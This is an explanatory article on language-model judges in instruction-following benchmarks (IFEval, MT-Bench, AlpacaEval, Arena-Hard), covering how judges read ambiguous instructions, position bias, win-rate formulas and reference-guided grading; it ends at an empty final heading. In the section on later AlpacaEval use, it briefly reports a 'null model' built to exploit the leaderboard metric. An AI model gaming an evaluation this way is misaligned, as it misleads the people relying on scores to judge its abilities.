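# Language-model judges as interpreters of instructions in MT-Bench, AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard and rubric-graded benchmarks

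## Who decides what an instruction asked for

An instruction-following benchmark is a fixed set of written requests and a procedure for scoring how well a language model carries them out. Researchers and developers use these benchmarks to compare chat assistants. Some requests are easy to score. If a prompt asks for 25 sentences, anyone can count them. Others are hard to score because nobody can write down in advance every acceptable travel blog post or every good plain-language explanation of inflation. For these requests, benchmark makers often use a second language model to score the answers.

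A test of this sort involves three parties. The *instruction writer* wrote the prompt and wants the request carried out. The *tested model* produces the answer. The *judge* is the language model that reads the instruction and the answer and returns a verdict or a score. Both models have to interpret the instruction, the tested model to answer it and the judge to decide whether the answer did what the writer wanted. The writer usually takes no part in the judging. The judge can therefore fail a good answer because it reads the instruction differently from the writer, or pass a bad one because it makes the same mistake as the tested model.

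### Programs, answer keys and judges

Before chat assistants became common, most benchmarks relied on an answer key. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the limits of a key with a question from MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam for language models. The question asks what happens if the US Federal Reserve buys bonds in the secondary market, and a script can grade the response by comparing the chosen letter with the key. The imagined user then asks for three examples of how this affects daily life. A program could count the examples, but no key could list every acceptable set of three. Zheng and colleagues add that measuring how closely the wording matches a reference answer doesn't help either.

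One response to this difficulty is to ask only for things that a program can check. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, a benchmark of 541 prompts built on that principle. It uses 25 types of "verifiable instruction", including a minimum number of words, a required keyword, a ban on commas and output in JSON. The researchers appended one to three such instructions at random to a base prompt, used a language model to remove illogical combinations and vary the phrasing, and then edited the results by hand. One prompt asks who built the first artificial ice rink and requires a reply of fewer than 487 words, a limit that probably no user ever needed. Because IFEval's instructions have almost no writer's intention behind them, the program can check replies only against the wording.

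Even here somebody has to interpret. Zhou and colleagues give the example of an email that must end with "P.S. I do like the cake". If the tested model puts the cake sentence in bold, the formatting asterisks defeat a plain text match, though most people would say that the model had done as it was told. So IFEval reports two scores. The strict score runs the check on the answer as it stands. The loose score runs it on eight versions of the answer and counts the instruction as followed if any version passes:

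followed_loose(answer, instruction) = true if followed(T(answer), instruction) is true for at least one transformation T.

The transformations remove bold and italic marks, the first line (to skip an opening such as "Sure, here it is:") and the last line. The loose check tries them singly and in every combination, along with the unaltered answer, which makes eight versions. It can also wrongly pass an answer, since one that breaks a word limit may come in under it once the first line is removed. When Zhou and colleagues ran GPT-4 in late 2023, it followed every verifiable instruction in 76.9% of prompts on the strict check and 79.3% on the loose one. Google's smaller PaLM 2 S scored 43.1% and 47.0%. These small gaps come entirely from a decision about what counts as following an instruction. Someone also has to decide how far an answer can be from the target when IFEval asks for "around"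 a given number of words.

The larger problem with this method is that it leaves out instructions a program can't check. Another IFEval prompt asks for a funny, memorable name for a new time zone and tells the model to repeat the request word for word first. A program can verify the repetition, but none of the 25 checks measures whether the name is funny. Zhou and colleagues themselves cite "write with a funny tone" as an instruction whose standard is unclear. Zhou and Shbita (2026), in *Evaluating Ill-Defined Tasks in Large Language Models*, tested a dummy model that outputs "AAA" whatever the prompt. It scored 17.55 on IFEval, close to the 19.72 of GPT-2, a very early language model. They also cite work by Dong and colleagues in which IFEval scores fell by as much as 61.8% after the prompts were reworded or reordered, which casts doubt on IFEval as a test of whether models understand what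 they are asked to do.

Program-checked grading has spread anyway. *MM-IFEval-Pro* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for models that handle both images and text, lists IFBench, FollowBench and ComplexBench among IFEval's successors, along with training methods that reward a model for passing such checks. According to Zhou and Shbita, FollowBench and ComplexBench already combine program checks with a judge. MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions that Zheng and colleagues wrote by hand, relies on a judge for all its automated scoring. A judge can at least try to assess whether a name is funny, but nobody has guaranteed that it interprets instructions competently, which is the reason Zhou and colleagues gave for avoiding judges.

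### The reference position

Each of these methods compares the answer with one interpretation, or *reading*, of the instruction. The reading used for this comparison holds the *reference position*. In IFEval, that reading comes from the people who wrote the checking code, and in a multiple-choice exam, from whoever compiled the answer key. For open-ended requests, several readings could hold the reference position.

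The person who wrote an instruction is the obvious one to decide what it asked for. On Chatbot Arena, a public site where users send a prompt to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer, the person who votes is the person who asked. A third party can also decide. For MT-Bench, Zheng and colleagues recruited 58 labelers, mostly graduate students, to compare answers to questions that the labelers had not written. They could bring care and knowledge to the task, but like any other reader, they had to guess what each question asked for. A benchmark maker can instead write down their reading of an instruction as a *rubric*, a list of requirements for that instruction, and have the judge apply it. The rubric's author then decides what the instruction asked for, at least as far as the judge reads the rubric as its author did.

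If a benchmark supplies none of these, the judge decides by default what the instruction asked for. It has the text of the instruction and perhaps some general advice about quality, and its own reading settles the rest. Zheng and colleagues present the judge as a surrogate for humans, which is a claim that its verdicts will match human ones. That claim can be tested empirically, but the judge's reading decides each case whether or not the claim is true.

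### Three accounts of success

Which of these candidates should serve as the reference depends on what counts as successfully communicating a request. Philosophers of language have argued over this for decades, and the feeling of having understood does little to settle it. Pagin (2008) observes in *What is Communicative Success?* that people are usually confident they have understood a newspaper or a casual remark, and may be right and even justified, without having a clear idea of what successful communication is.

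On one account, the hearer succeeds by recovering what the speaker meant. The usual starting point is Grice's *Meaning* (1957), which holds that to mean something by an utterance is to intend it to produce an effect in an audience, partly through the audience's recognition of that intention. A policeman who waves at a car to stop it means something by the wave, whereas if he stood in its way, the driver would not need to recognise his intention in order to stop. Grice was defining meaning rather than success, but it follows readily that the hearer succeeds by recognising the speaker's intention. *Mutual Beliefs and Communicative Success* (Kotatko, 2000) describes this as a match between the speaker's communicative intention and the audience's interpretation, and argues that it does not fit every kind of communication.

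Even a response that matches what the writer wanted may not show that the model understood the instruction. Valente's *On Successful Communication, Intentions and False Beliefs* discusses a case devised by the philosopher Buchanan. Smith, forbidden to speak for the day, draws a mountain to show that he wants to see a cowboy film called *Flat-top Mountain*. Jones mistakes the drawing for a cowboy hat but still correctly concludes that Smith wants to see that film. A tested model can likewise misread an instruction and give the writer what they wanted, if its habitual way of answering happens to fit.

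A benchmark built on this account would need a record of what each writer meant, preferably made before any answers came in. Grice notes that people sometimes settle doubts about what a speaker meant by asking the speaker afterwards, and that in the hardest cases the reply "is more like a decision" about how to take the words than a memory of what the speaker meant. An instruction writer who has already seen two answers could easily make such a decision without noticing.

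On a rival account, the hearer succeeds by grasping what the words publicly mean, whatever the speaker had in mind. This account relies on sentence-meaning rather than speaker-meaning, a distinction that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning and Communication* presents as central to Grice's theory. The standard is more convenient for a benchmark because it relies on evidence about usage, which a panel of competent readers can supply, rather than on a private intention. But the benchmark would have to specify whose usage counts and which level of meaning to judge. Someone who says "Can you pass the salt?" has literally asked about an ability, and a bare "yes" answers that question. Valente distinguishes the standing meaning of the words, what a speaker says with them on an occasion, and what the speaker implies, and shows that a hearer can succeed at one level while failing at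 another. In an example he takes from Pagin, Anna invites Bob to the movies and Bob replies that he has to go to "her" bank, pointing at Claire. Anna may think of a riverbank, and of the wrong woman, and still correctly infer that Bob is busy.

On a more practical standard, a request succeeds when the speaker accepts the response as what she wanted. Two recent accounts come close to this standard, though neither says outright that acceptance is success. Pollock (2020), in *Context and communicative success*, argues that people mostly speak to bring something about, such as getting the salt passed, and that the hearer need only understand in the ways that matter to that aim. Hernández-Conde, in *An Expectation-Based View of Human Communication*, does not require shared meanings or shared intentions, and bases his account on what is available to the speaker, including her own expectations.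 A benchmark based on this standard would need the writer of each request to look at the answer, as happens in Chatbot Arena.

A user's acceptance of an answer doesn't establish that the answer did what the instruction asked, because people accept things for many reasons. A user may vote for an answer that ignored the request but was more useful than what they asked for, or for one containing an error they cannot detect. A vote between two answers also shows only which one the user preferred, and both may have misread the request. Grice would separate what the user meant from what the user accepts. He counts only a speaker's primary intention towards what an utterance means, so if I tell a man something hoping he will act on it, that action is not part of what I meant.

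### "Now, explain them again like I'm five"

A sample MT-Bench question in Zheng and colleagues' paper shows how much the choice can matter. The first turn asks how economic indicators such as GDP, inflation and unemployment are correlated, and how fiscal and monetary policy affect them. The second turn reads: "Now, explain them again like I'm five."

This could be a request for plain language addressed to an adult. It could also be a request for words that a real five-year-old could follow. Consider an answer invented for the purpose:

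GDP is the value of everything a country makes in a year. When it grows, businesses usually need more workers, so fewer people are out of a job. If people then try to buy more than the shops can supply, prices go up, which is called inflation. To slow inflation, the central bank can make borrowing more expensive, or the government can raise taxes.

The answer passes if it is meant for an adult who found the first explanation too technical, because it covers all three indicators and both kinds of policy in everyday words. It fails if it is meant for an actual five-year-old, to whom "borrowing" and "taxes" mean little and who is unlikely to follow a chain of causes through the whole economy. If the tested model had instead told a story about a village with ten toy cars, where every child's pocket money suddenly doubles and the cars become more expensive, a five-year-old might enjoy it and even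 learn something. An adult would get a rough idea of inflation but learn nothing about unemployment or the central bank.

Grice's criteria favour reading the question as a request for an explanation suited to an adult. He holds that we presume a speaker to intend what people normally convey by an expression, and that we settle doubts by asking which intention fits the speaker's evident purpose. A man who calls for a "pump" at a fire does not want a bicycle pump. Somebody who has just asked about the correlation between GDP and unemployment is presumably not five, and the word "again" suggests that the same person still wants the same material. But researchers wrote MT-Bench's questions as a test, and another of their second turns tells the model to rewrite its blog post with every sentence starting with the letter A. They may well have intended the age limit as a strict constraint too. The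 published question does not settle it, and asking the writer today might only produce what Grice describes as a decision about how to take the words, rather than a memory of the original intention.

Public usage tends to support the same reading but doesn't settle the question. The Reddit forum Explain Like I'm Five defines the phrase as a request for simplified explanations that a layperson can understand, and its rules exclude answers aimed at literal five-year-olds. The forum presumably needed that rule because some people took the phrase literally. Reddit itself played on the literal meaning in 2013, when it named a comic video series after the forum, according to How-To Geek's *What Does ELI5 Mean and How Do You Use It*. The presenters explained the Syrian crisis and philosophy to actual five-year-olds.

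Under the acceptance standard, the verdict could differ from user to user. A student cramming for an exam would choose the plain account, a parent at bedtime would choose the toy cars, and neither would be mistaken. MT-Bench has no such user to ask, and its default prompt for comparing two-turn conversations doesn't indicate which five-year-old the question referred to. The prompt gives the judge both questions, both models' answers and a list of general qualities such as helpfulness and level of detail.

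## Grading without a stated standard: MT-Bench and AlpacaEval

AlpacaEval, which Stanford researchers released in 2023, relies on a judge, as MT-Bench does. The two benchmarks turn verdicts into scores differently, but neither gives the judge a description of what the instruction writer wanted.

### How MT-Bench arrives at a score

Zheng and colleagues wrote ten questions in each of eight categories: writing, roleplay, extraction, reasoning, mathematics, coding, science and engineering, and the humanities and social sciences. Each question has two turns, so a tested model produces 160 answers. In *pairwise comparison*, the judge receives two models' answers to the same question, writes a short explanation and then outputs A, B or C, where C means a tie. In *single-answer grading*, it receives one model's answer, writes an explanation and gives a rating from 1 to 10. For mathematics and similar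 questions, the judge can also receive a reference answer.

Pairwise comparison takes much more work as the number of models grows, since ten models make 45 pairs and twenty make 190. Single-answer grading takes one pass per model. Zheng and colleagues warn that it may miss subtle differences between answers and that the ratings are likely to shift if the judge changes, but they chose it for the published score because it is simpler and scales better. A model's MT-Bench score is the average of its 160 ratings. With GPT-4 as the judge in 2023, GPT-4 itself scored 8.99 and GPT-3.5 scored 7.94. Vicuna-13B, an open chat model built from LLaMA-13B, scored 6.39, and LLaMA-13B scored 2.61.

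The second turns caused an early problem when Zheng and colleagues gave the judge each turn in a separate prompt. In one case they print, a user asks for five artworks that could become interactive experiences for children, and then for a concrete plan for "your second example". Assistant A's second example was Dalí's *The Persistence of Memory*, and it wrote a plan for that painting. Assistant B's second example was the *Mona Lisa*. GPT-4 interpreted "your second example" as the *Mona Lisa* for both assistants, so it marked down Assistant A even though A had followed the instruction.

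Showing the judge both complete conversations in one prompt greatly reduced such errors. Zheng and colleagues say this prompt asks the judge to focus on the second question, but the version in their appendix has no such line. They could spot the *Mona Lisa* mistake because "your second example" can sensibly refer to only one thing in each conversation, whereas a misreading of a vaguer request is much harder to catch.

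### What the MT-Bench prompts leave open

The default prompt for pairwise comparison tells the judge to choose the assistant that "follows the user's instructions and answers the user's question better". It then lists "factors such as" helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. Most of the rest concerns fairness, with instructions to ignore the answers' order and length and the assistants' names, and to be as objective as possible. The prompt gives no information about who is asking or why, and it doesn't rank the six factors.

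The prompt for single-answer grading contains even less. It keeps the six factors but drops the sentence about following the user's instructions, and the judge is told only to rate the response's "quality". The prompt for questions with a reference answer names correctness and helpfulness instead. Zheng and colleagues cite these two templates for the MT-Bench score, so the main score of a benchmark designed to test instruction following comes from prompts that don't mention instruction following. A capable judge will presumably treat an ignored instruction as a failure of helpfulness or relevance, but it has to decide for itself how much to lower the rating.

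One question tells the model to rewrite its Hawaii blog post with every sentence starting with the letter A. Suppose one model writes a lively post but starts two sentences with other letters, while another follows the rule and writes a stilted one. A judge that reads the rule as strict will prefer the stilted post, but one that reads it as a playful constraint on travel writing may prefer the lively post and can cite creativity in support. The judge prompt allows either verdict. For "like I'm five", the listed factors may even lead the judge away from the request, since they include depth and level of detail, which someone asking for a simple explanation might gladly give up.

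Zheng and colleagues' paper contains a real example, in a screenshot of the page used to collect human votes. The task was to write four catchy and scientifically accurate headlines about a bio-energy discovery, "while carefully handling the ethical dilemmas". One assistant's headlines mention ethics and the other's don't. GPT-4 chose the headlines that mention ethics, on the grounds that the others failed to address the dilemmas, and the page notifies the human voter that this judgment disagrees with their own. GPT-4's reading is reasonable, but someone could also read the request as a warning to stay out of trouble, and a headline that leaves the ethics to the article might then count as careful handling. GPT-4's explanation doesn't mention this possibility.

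Human judges had the same difficulty, because Zheng and colleagues showed their labelers almost the same text they gave GPT-4, adding a request to use the tie button sparingly. The labelers also had to decide for themselves how to weigh creativity against accuracy.

GPT-4 seems to make these decisions fairly consistently. Zheng and colleagues converted its single-answer ratings into comparisons and checked them against its pairwise verdicts. On first turns, the two methods agreed in 97% of cases when neither gave a tie, and in 70% when the count included ties and verdicts that changed with the order of the answers. They conclude that GPT-4 has "a relatively stable internal rubric". A stable rubric makes scores easier to reproduce, but nobody wrote this one down, and a judge can consistently apply the wrong standard.

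They also acknowledge that their score merges accuracy, relevance and creativity into one number, which makes a change in the score hard to interpret. When they trained the base model LLaMA-7B on about 3,000 selected conversations, its MT-Bench score rose from 2.74 to 5.95, while its score on the MMLU exam rose only from 35.2 to 37.3. They interpret this to mean that a small dataset can quickly teach a model "a style preferred by GPT-4". The training may also have taught the model to do what users ask, which base models do poorly, and the MT-Bench score can't distinguish between the two explanations.

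### AlpacaEval's win rate

AlpacaEval compares each tested model with a fixed baseline model. Its developers assembled 805 instructions from five existing datasets, according to the *AlpacaEval* page on PyPI, the main index of Python software. Most of the instructions are short, such as "How did US states get their names?" The *alpaca_eval* page in the documentation for EvalScope, an evaluation toolkit, gives an average length of about 165 characters, which leaves the writer little room to explain a purpose.

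For each instruction, the benchmark already holds a *baseline answer* from another model. In the current version, the software pairs the tested model's answer with the baseline answer, puts the two in random order and labels them "m" and "M". The judge reads the instruction and both answers and replies with one label. The software doesn't just record which label the judge chose. It uses the probabilities that the judge model assigned to the labels to calculate a preference between 0 and 1, and then averages these preferences. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, define the result, the *win rate*, as an expected value, which for the 805 instructions comes to:

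win rate(m, b) = 100 × (1/805) × Σ f(z_m, z_b, x)

Here x is an instruction, z_m is the tested model's answer, z_b is the baseline's answer, and f is the judge's probability of preferring z_m. The sum runs over all instructions. Two identical answers count as 0.5, so the baseline scores 50% against itself. If the tested model and the baseline swap roles, a win rate of 30% becomes 70%.

Suppose a benchmark had only four instructions, and the judge preferred the tested model's answers with probabilities of 0.95, 0.60, 0.55 and 0.10. The win rate is the average of these probabilities, 55%. If each preference counted as a win or a loss instead, the tested model would win three out of four and score 75%. The probabilities keep some information about how close the contests were, but they don't show why a contest was close. A preference of 0.55 could mean that the two answers are about equally good,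 or that each is clearly better on a different reading of the instruction.

The first version of AlpacaEval did count wins and losses. The developers changed this in January 2024, along with the baseline and the judge:

| | Version 1 (2023) | Version 2 (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline answers from | text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model | GPT-4 Turbo |
| Judge | GPT-4 | GPT-4 Turbo |
| Judge's output | a ranking of the two answers | one label |
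| Preference | win or loss | probability |
| Win rate of GPT-4 | 95.3% | 23.6% |
| Win rate of Alpaca-7B | 26.5% | 2.6% |

The win rates for version 1 come from the developers' documentation on PyPI, and those for version 2 from Dubois and colleagues. GPT-4's win rate probably fell mostly because it faced a much stronger opponent in version 2, though the judge and the scoring changed at the same time. GPT-4 had not become worse at following instructions. In March 2024, the developers also changed the default to a length-adjusted win rate, which estimates the result if both answers had the same length.

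A win rate also depends on the baseline in another way. If the tested model and the baseline both misunderstand an instruction, the judge still has to choose one of them, and the tested model can receive nearly a full point if its answer is better written. A high win rate therefore means that the judge preferred the tested model's answers to the baseline's, but it doesn't measure how many instructions the model followed.

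The judge's instructions are also less detailed than in MT-Bench. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reproduces the version 2 prompt, which instructs the judge to assess the "quality and relevance" of the answers and to pick the model with "the best output from a human perspective". The prompt doesn't specify that this should be the perspective of the person who wrote the instruction.

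The version 1 prompt set a more definite standard, the ranking that "the majority of humans would give". *UniCBE* (2025) keeps that line in its adaptation. Researchers who borrow a prompt can also substitute their own standard. *REAL* (2024) adapts the version 2 prompt but replaces "quality" with "accuracy and harmlessness" as the basis for judgment in the opening line. A cautious answer that omits half of what the user asked for could do better under that change, although the procedure and the form of the score stay the same.

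The version 2 judge outputs only a label, so nobody can check how it interpreted an instruction. The developers also offer a variant that explains its choices, and they print its verdict on the question about US states. The variant preferred the baseline answer because that answer was more detailed, had bold headings and covered more categories of name, and it described the tested model's answer as "accurate but less comprehensive". Someone writing a school project might agree, but someone who was idly curious could well have preferred the less comprehensive answer. The question doesn't indicate which kind of person was asking.

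### Swapping the two answers

A verdict on two answers should at least depend on their content. One simple test is to show the judge the same pair twice, in opposite orders. If the winner changes, something other than the content affected the verdict.

In an example from Zheng and colleagues, GPT-3.5 and Vicuna-13B explain business etiquette in Japan. GPT-4 judged whichever answer came first to be more detailed and to cover a wider range of topics. It cited topics such as dress code and language when GPT-3.5's answer came first, and forms of address and eye contact when Vicuna-13B's did. Each answer does include topics that the other lacks, so both explanations sound sensible, and a reader who saw only one would have no reason to suspect that the order had determined the verdict.

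To measure this *position bias*, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each first-turn MT-Bench question twice, producing 80 pairs of very similar answers, and had three models judge every pair in both orders. GPT-4 gave consistent verdicts in 65.0% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 46.2% and Claude-v1, an early model from Anthropic, in 23.8%. Most of the inconsistent verdicts favoured whichever answer came first. Claude-v1 did this in 75.0% of cases, partly because of how the assistants were labelled. Renaming them raised its consistency to 56.2%.

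The test is deliberately hard, and Zheng and colleagues point out that people can't always tell such similar answers apart either. But the judges could have declared a tie, and they always did when the two answers were identical. Position bias nearly disappeared when the answers clearly differed in quality. GPT-4 was consistent in 98.8% of comparisons between GPT-3.5 and the much weaker LLaMA-13B, but in only 67.5% of those between GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1. Position bias therefore mainly affects comparisons between models of similar strength, which is often where benchmark users most want a reliable verdict.

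Consistency also varied with the kind of question. It was 86% for both mathematics and coding, but 42% for writing and 36% for the humanities. The order of the answers therefore had the most influence on open-ended questions, which are the reason for using a judge. Consistent verdicts on mathematics were not necessarily accurate, since Zheng and colleagues found that judges were often confidently wrong there.

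Warning the judge about position bias helped very little. When Zheng and colleagues removed the warning from the prompt, along with the request for an explanation, GPT-4's consistency fell only from 65.0% to 62.5%, a difference of two pairs out of 80. Adding three examples of good judgments raised consistency to 77.5%, but GPT-4 still agreed with human voters about as often as before. The same examples switched GPT-3.5's bias from the first answer to the second.

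Zheng and colleagues' preferred remedy is to run every comparison in both orders, declare a winner only if the same answer wins twice, and count everything else as a tie. *AlpaGasus* (2023), a paper on training a chat model with less data, also counts one win and one draw as a win, which Zheng and colleagues would count as a tie.

AlpacaEval judges each pair once, in an order chosen at random for each instruction and kept the same for every tested model. Over 805 instructions the advantage of coming first should roughly cancel out, but randomizing the order doesn't make individual verdicts more reliable. A judge that always chose the first answer would give every model a win rate of about 50%. Under Zheng and colleagues' rule, the same judge would produce only ties, which would make the problem visible.

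Neither remedy affects how the judge reads the instruction. Swapping the answers only detects verdicts that don't depend on the answers' content. A judge that takes "like I'm five" to mean a literal five-year-old can prefer the answer with the toy cars in both orders and pass the test, even though it is grading against the wrong request.

### Use in 2025 and 2026

These measurements were all made on models from 2023, so they don't show how often a current model would change its verdict. They still matter for anyone who reads scores from that period or runs the benchmarks with their original settings.

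Researchers also used AlpacaEval to compare training methods. *RainbowPO* (Zhao, Winata and colleagues, 2024), for example, used it to compare ways of training a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Its method raised the length-adjusted win rate of Llama3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, from 22.92% to 51.66%, slightly above the 50% that GPT-4 Turbo scores against itself. Training on preferred answers may teach a model what judges like as well as what users mean, and either can raise the win rate, so this result doesn't show that the small model had become better than GPT-4 Turbo at understanding instructions. Zhao and colleagues also ran the comparison with Llama3 70B as a second judge, so the phrase "AlpacaEval 2 score" doesn't always identify the judge.

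Papers were still using the prompt in 2025. *Aligning Large Language Models with Implicit Preferences from User-Generated Content* (2025), another paper on training, uses it almost word for word. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) adapts it to conversations from Chatbot Arena and adds a tie option.

The public leaderboard has fared less well. When Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source projects, checked the leaderboard's code repository in March 2025, the last change was dated 27 December 2024. *What is AlpacaEval?*, a glossary entry from the software company Klu, recommends Arena-Hard-Auto and human voting on Arena as better maintained. It also reports that the top entry in the leaderboard data is a "null model" built to exploit the metric. *AlpacaEval 2.0*, a page on LLM Stats, which collects published scores, lists results for only four models, led by IBM's small Granite 3.3 8B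 Base. The site may miss results, but such a short list suggests that developers of leading models no longer report the score.

MT-Bench now serves partly as a record of earlier models. Stanford AIMS's *MT-Bench* entry provides GPT-4's ratings of 34 chat models, with the full answers and judgments. It lists the benchmark's saturation status as "No", meaning that models have not yet reached its ceiling. That is hard to reconcile with GPT-4's 2023 score of 8.99 out of 10, which left about one point for later models to show improvement.

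Anyone can still run AlpacaEval, and the EvalScope toolkit offers all 805 instructions. EvalScope's default judge is the GPT-4 Turbo preview that AlpacaEval's developers adopted in January 2024. The baseline answers also come from GPT-4 Turbo, and the toolkit reports only the win rate without the adjustment for length. With these settings, a new model's score measures how often GPT-4 Turbo, a model from an earlier generation, prefers the new model's answers to its own.

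## Grading against the judge's own answer: MT-Bench references and Arena-Hard

The judges described so far read the tested models' answers before working out their own, which can cause them to make mistakes on calculation questions. Zheng and colleagues give an example in which Benjamin buys five novels at $20 each, three history books at $30 each and two philosophy books at $45 each. One model gave the total as $115 and the other as $295. GPT-4 correctly calculated subtotals of $100, $90 and $90, but wrongly added them up to $295 and judged the second model correct. The correct total is $280, which GPT-4 gave when asked the question separately. In another example, two models called a true statement about fruit prices false. GPT-4 judged both answers correct, although it called the statement true when answering on its own.

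### Solving the problem first

Zheng and colleagues tried two remedies on ten mathematics questions, with answers from LLaMA-13B and Vicuna-13B. GPT-4 judged each pair of answers in both orders, giving 20 verdicts, and a verdict counted as a failure if GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as correct. GPT-4 failed 14 times with the default prompt and 6 times when instructed to solve the problem step by step before comparing the answers.

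That prompt instructs the judge to work "independently", but the judge can already see the two answers. One of the remaining errors came from a question about how many integers satisfy |x + 5| < 10. These integers run from −14 to 4, so there are 19. One model answered 19, and the other found the right range but miscounted it as 20. GPT-4's own solution copied the second model's working, including the miscount, and GPT-4 then marked the answer of 19 as wrong. It had the correct answer, 19, when it was given the question separately.

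*Reference-guided grading* separates answering the question from grading the answers. The judge model first answers the question in a prompt containing only that question. The benchmark's software then pastes this answer into the grading prompt as a reference, and the judge compares the tested models' answers with it. Failures fell to 3 out of 20. With only ten questions, the difference between 6 and 3 could easily be chance, but the fall from 14 is harder to attribute to chance.

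The method works well for arithmetic because there is one correct total and the judge can usually find it when nothing distracts it. Most of the grading is then checking whether two numbers match. The method fails if the judge gets the problem wrong, because nothing checks the reference. If GPT-4 is both the judge and the model being tested, it writes both the reference and the answer, so a mistake it makes in both will pass as correct.

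Even a mathematics question can be open to interpretation. In one MT-Bench question, f(x) = 4x³ − 9x − 14, and the second turn is to find x such that f(x) = 0. The only real solution is 2, but −1 ± (√3/2)i are also solutions. The question doesn't specify whether x must be real, so the judge's own reference answer would determine how it is interpreted. A model that lists all three solutions could seem to have added something unnecessary if the reference gives only 2, while a plain "2" could seem incomplete if the reference lists all three.

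This happens much more often with open-ended requests. The judge's own answer makes one reading of the instruction the reference before the judge sees the other answers. Suppose the judge responds to "like I'm five" with a story about toy cars. A plain explanation for adults will then look like a departure from the reference, although many people who use the phrase want one. Writing the reference first keeps the judge from copying mistakes in the answers it grades, but it also means they can't alert it to a reading it hadn't considered. Zheng and colleagues' test contains only mathematics, so it can't show how serious this problem is.

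### How Arena-Hard chooses its prompts

MT-Bench uses reference answers only for mathematics and similar questions, while Arena-Hard, a benchmark from researchers at UC Berkeley, has the judge write its own answer to every prompt. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) describes BenchBuilder, the automated pipeline used to build Arena-Hard, which picks difficult prompts from a large collection.

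Li and colleagues started with 200,000 user prompts from Chatbot Arena and removed duplicates, multi-turn conversations and non-English prompts. Software grouped the rest into about 4,000 topics. GPT-4 Turbo then judged which of seven qualities each prompt had: specificity, domain knowledge, complexity, problem-solving, creativity, technical accuracy and real-world application. This labelling cost about $500. Each prompt's score was the number of qualities it was judged to have. Li and colleagues discarded prompts that scored below 6 and topics that averaged below 5, then drew two prompts from each of 250 randomly chosen topics. A post on the benchmark by Arena, the organisation behind Chatbot Arena, gives the topic cut-off as 6 instead.

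To judge specificity, GPT-4 Turbo had to decide whether a prompt asks for a well-defined output "without leaving any ambiguity". But a prompt needs only six of the seven qualities, so it can fail this test and still enter the benchmark. This leeway may matter because, by GPT-3.5 Turbo's labels, nearly every prompt that would pass the filter lacks one quality. Of the 75,000 Chatbot Arena prompts that Li and colleagues had it label, 17.9% had at least six qualities and only 0.2% had all seven. The missing quality is probably most often creativity, the rarest of the seven, but Li and colleagues don't report how often it was specificity.

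The label also depends on which ambiguities the labelling model detects. In one prompt that received all seven qualities, the user wants a program "to detect number of faces in each frame of any video using pytorch" and to display the number in the final edited video. PyTorch is a library for building neural networks, so the user may want a new detector trained from scratch, perhaps for a course, or may be happy with a few lines that load an existing one. A programmer would probably ask which, but GPT-4 Turbo labelled the prompt as leaving no ambiguity.

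To check these labels, Li and colleagues had GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro label 200 prompts as well. They treated the majority vote of these three models as the correct label, and GPT-4 Turbo agreed with it 85.6% of the time. This shows that the labels don't depend much on one model's quirks. But prompts marked as unambiguous may still be ambiguous to people, because all four models could overlook the same second reading and agree on the label.

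The filter leaves mostly well-defined technical problems. Li and colleagues cite "Flirty Texting Strategies", and Arena cites "Design Styles and Influences", as low-scoring topics with trivial or ambiguous questions. A judge's own answer is a more useful standard for well-defined problems, but a benchmark made of them shows less about how models handle the vague requests that people also make.

### From verdict to score

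The tested model answers all 500 prompts, and the software pairs each answer with one from a fixed baseline model, originally a GPT-4 version from March 2023. The judge first writes its own answer to the prompt. It then compares the two answers with its own, corrects any mistakes, considers whether they are helpful, relevant and concise, and looks for missing information. It chooses one of five verdicts: either answer is significantly or slightly better, or the two tie. The judge does this twice, with the order of the answers swapped, so each tested model receives 1,000 verdicts.

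The judge's instructions also contain a rule about ambiguity that MT-Bench and AlpacaEval lack. If a prompt has more than one interpretation, asking for clarification counts as more helpful than answering on an assumption. This rule is sensible but fits poorly with the rest of the procedure. The judge must first write its own answer, which may make it less inclined to think that the prompt needed clarifying. The tested model also has only one turn, so even a good clarifying question gets no reply, and the judge has to compare that question with the baseline's complete answer.

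Arena-Hard turns the verdicts into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a standard way to rank competitors from the results of their contests. Each model m has a strength β_m, and the probability that it beats the baseline b is:

P(m beats b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β_m − β_b))

Software finds the strengths that best fit the verdicts. Because every contest involves the same baseline, the fitted probability in this basic form is the tested model's weighted share of wins. A significant preference counts as three wins, a slight one as one win and a tie as half a win. A model that slightly wins six verdicts out of ten and significantly loses the other four therefore has 6 wins against 12 losses, a win rate of 33% rather than the 60% it would have if all verdicts counted equally. Fitting strengths becomes more useful when the developers add terms for length and formatting, an adjustment known as style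 control.

Li and colleagues print a verdict that shows how the judge's own answer can affect a comparison. The user asks for a folk-style melody in ABC notation, which writes music as letters and numbers. The judge first composes its own tune, which it describes as having the "AAB form common in folk music". It then prefers GPT-4's tune to GPT-3.5 Turbo's, partly because the latter "does not follow the traditional AAB or AB form". It also objects to a rest, which it considers unusual for a folk tune. The user didn't ask for a particular form, and plenty of people would accept a simple tune with a rest in it. The judge introduced the AAB form when describing its own tune, though one example can't prove that it would have decided differently without composing first.

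The judge also missed a plain error even though it had written a correct tune itself. Both tested models declared four beats to the bar, but GPT-4's bars contain two beats and GPT-3.5 Turbo's contain three. The bars in the judge's tune match the metre it declared, yet it reported no significant mistakes in either answer.

Version 2.0 replaced the prompts with 500 new hard ones and 250 for creative writing, according to SourcePulse's *arena-hard-auto by lmarena*, a summary of the project's code repository. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, counts 253 coding prompts and 247 mathematics prompts, which together make up the entire hard set. The baseline for this set is OpenAI's o3-mini. The default judge in the code that Yorke used is GPT-4.1, but according to the project's documentation, the official setup uses Gemini 2.5 as the judge and applies style control, with GPT-4.1 as a second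 option for users of OpenAI's API. Because the judge can differ, a version 2.0 score should be reported with the judge's name.

### Four judges, and questions they can't answer

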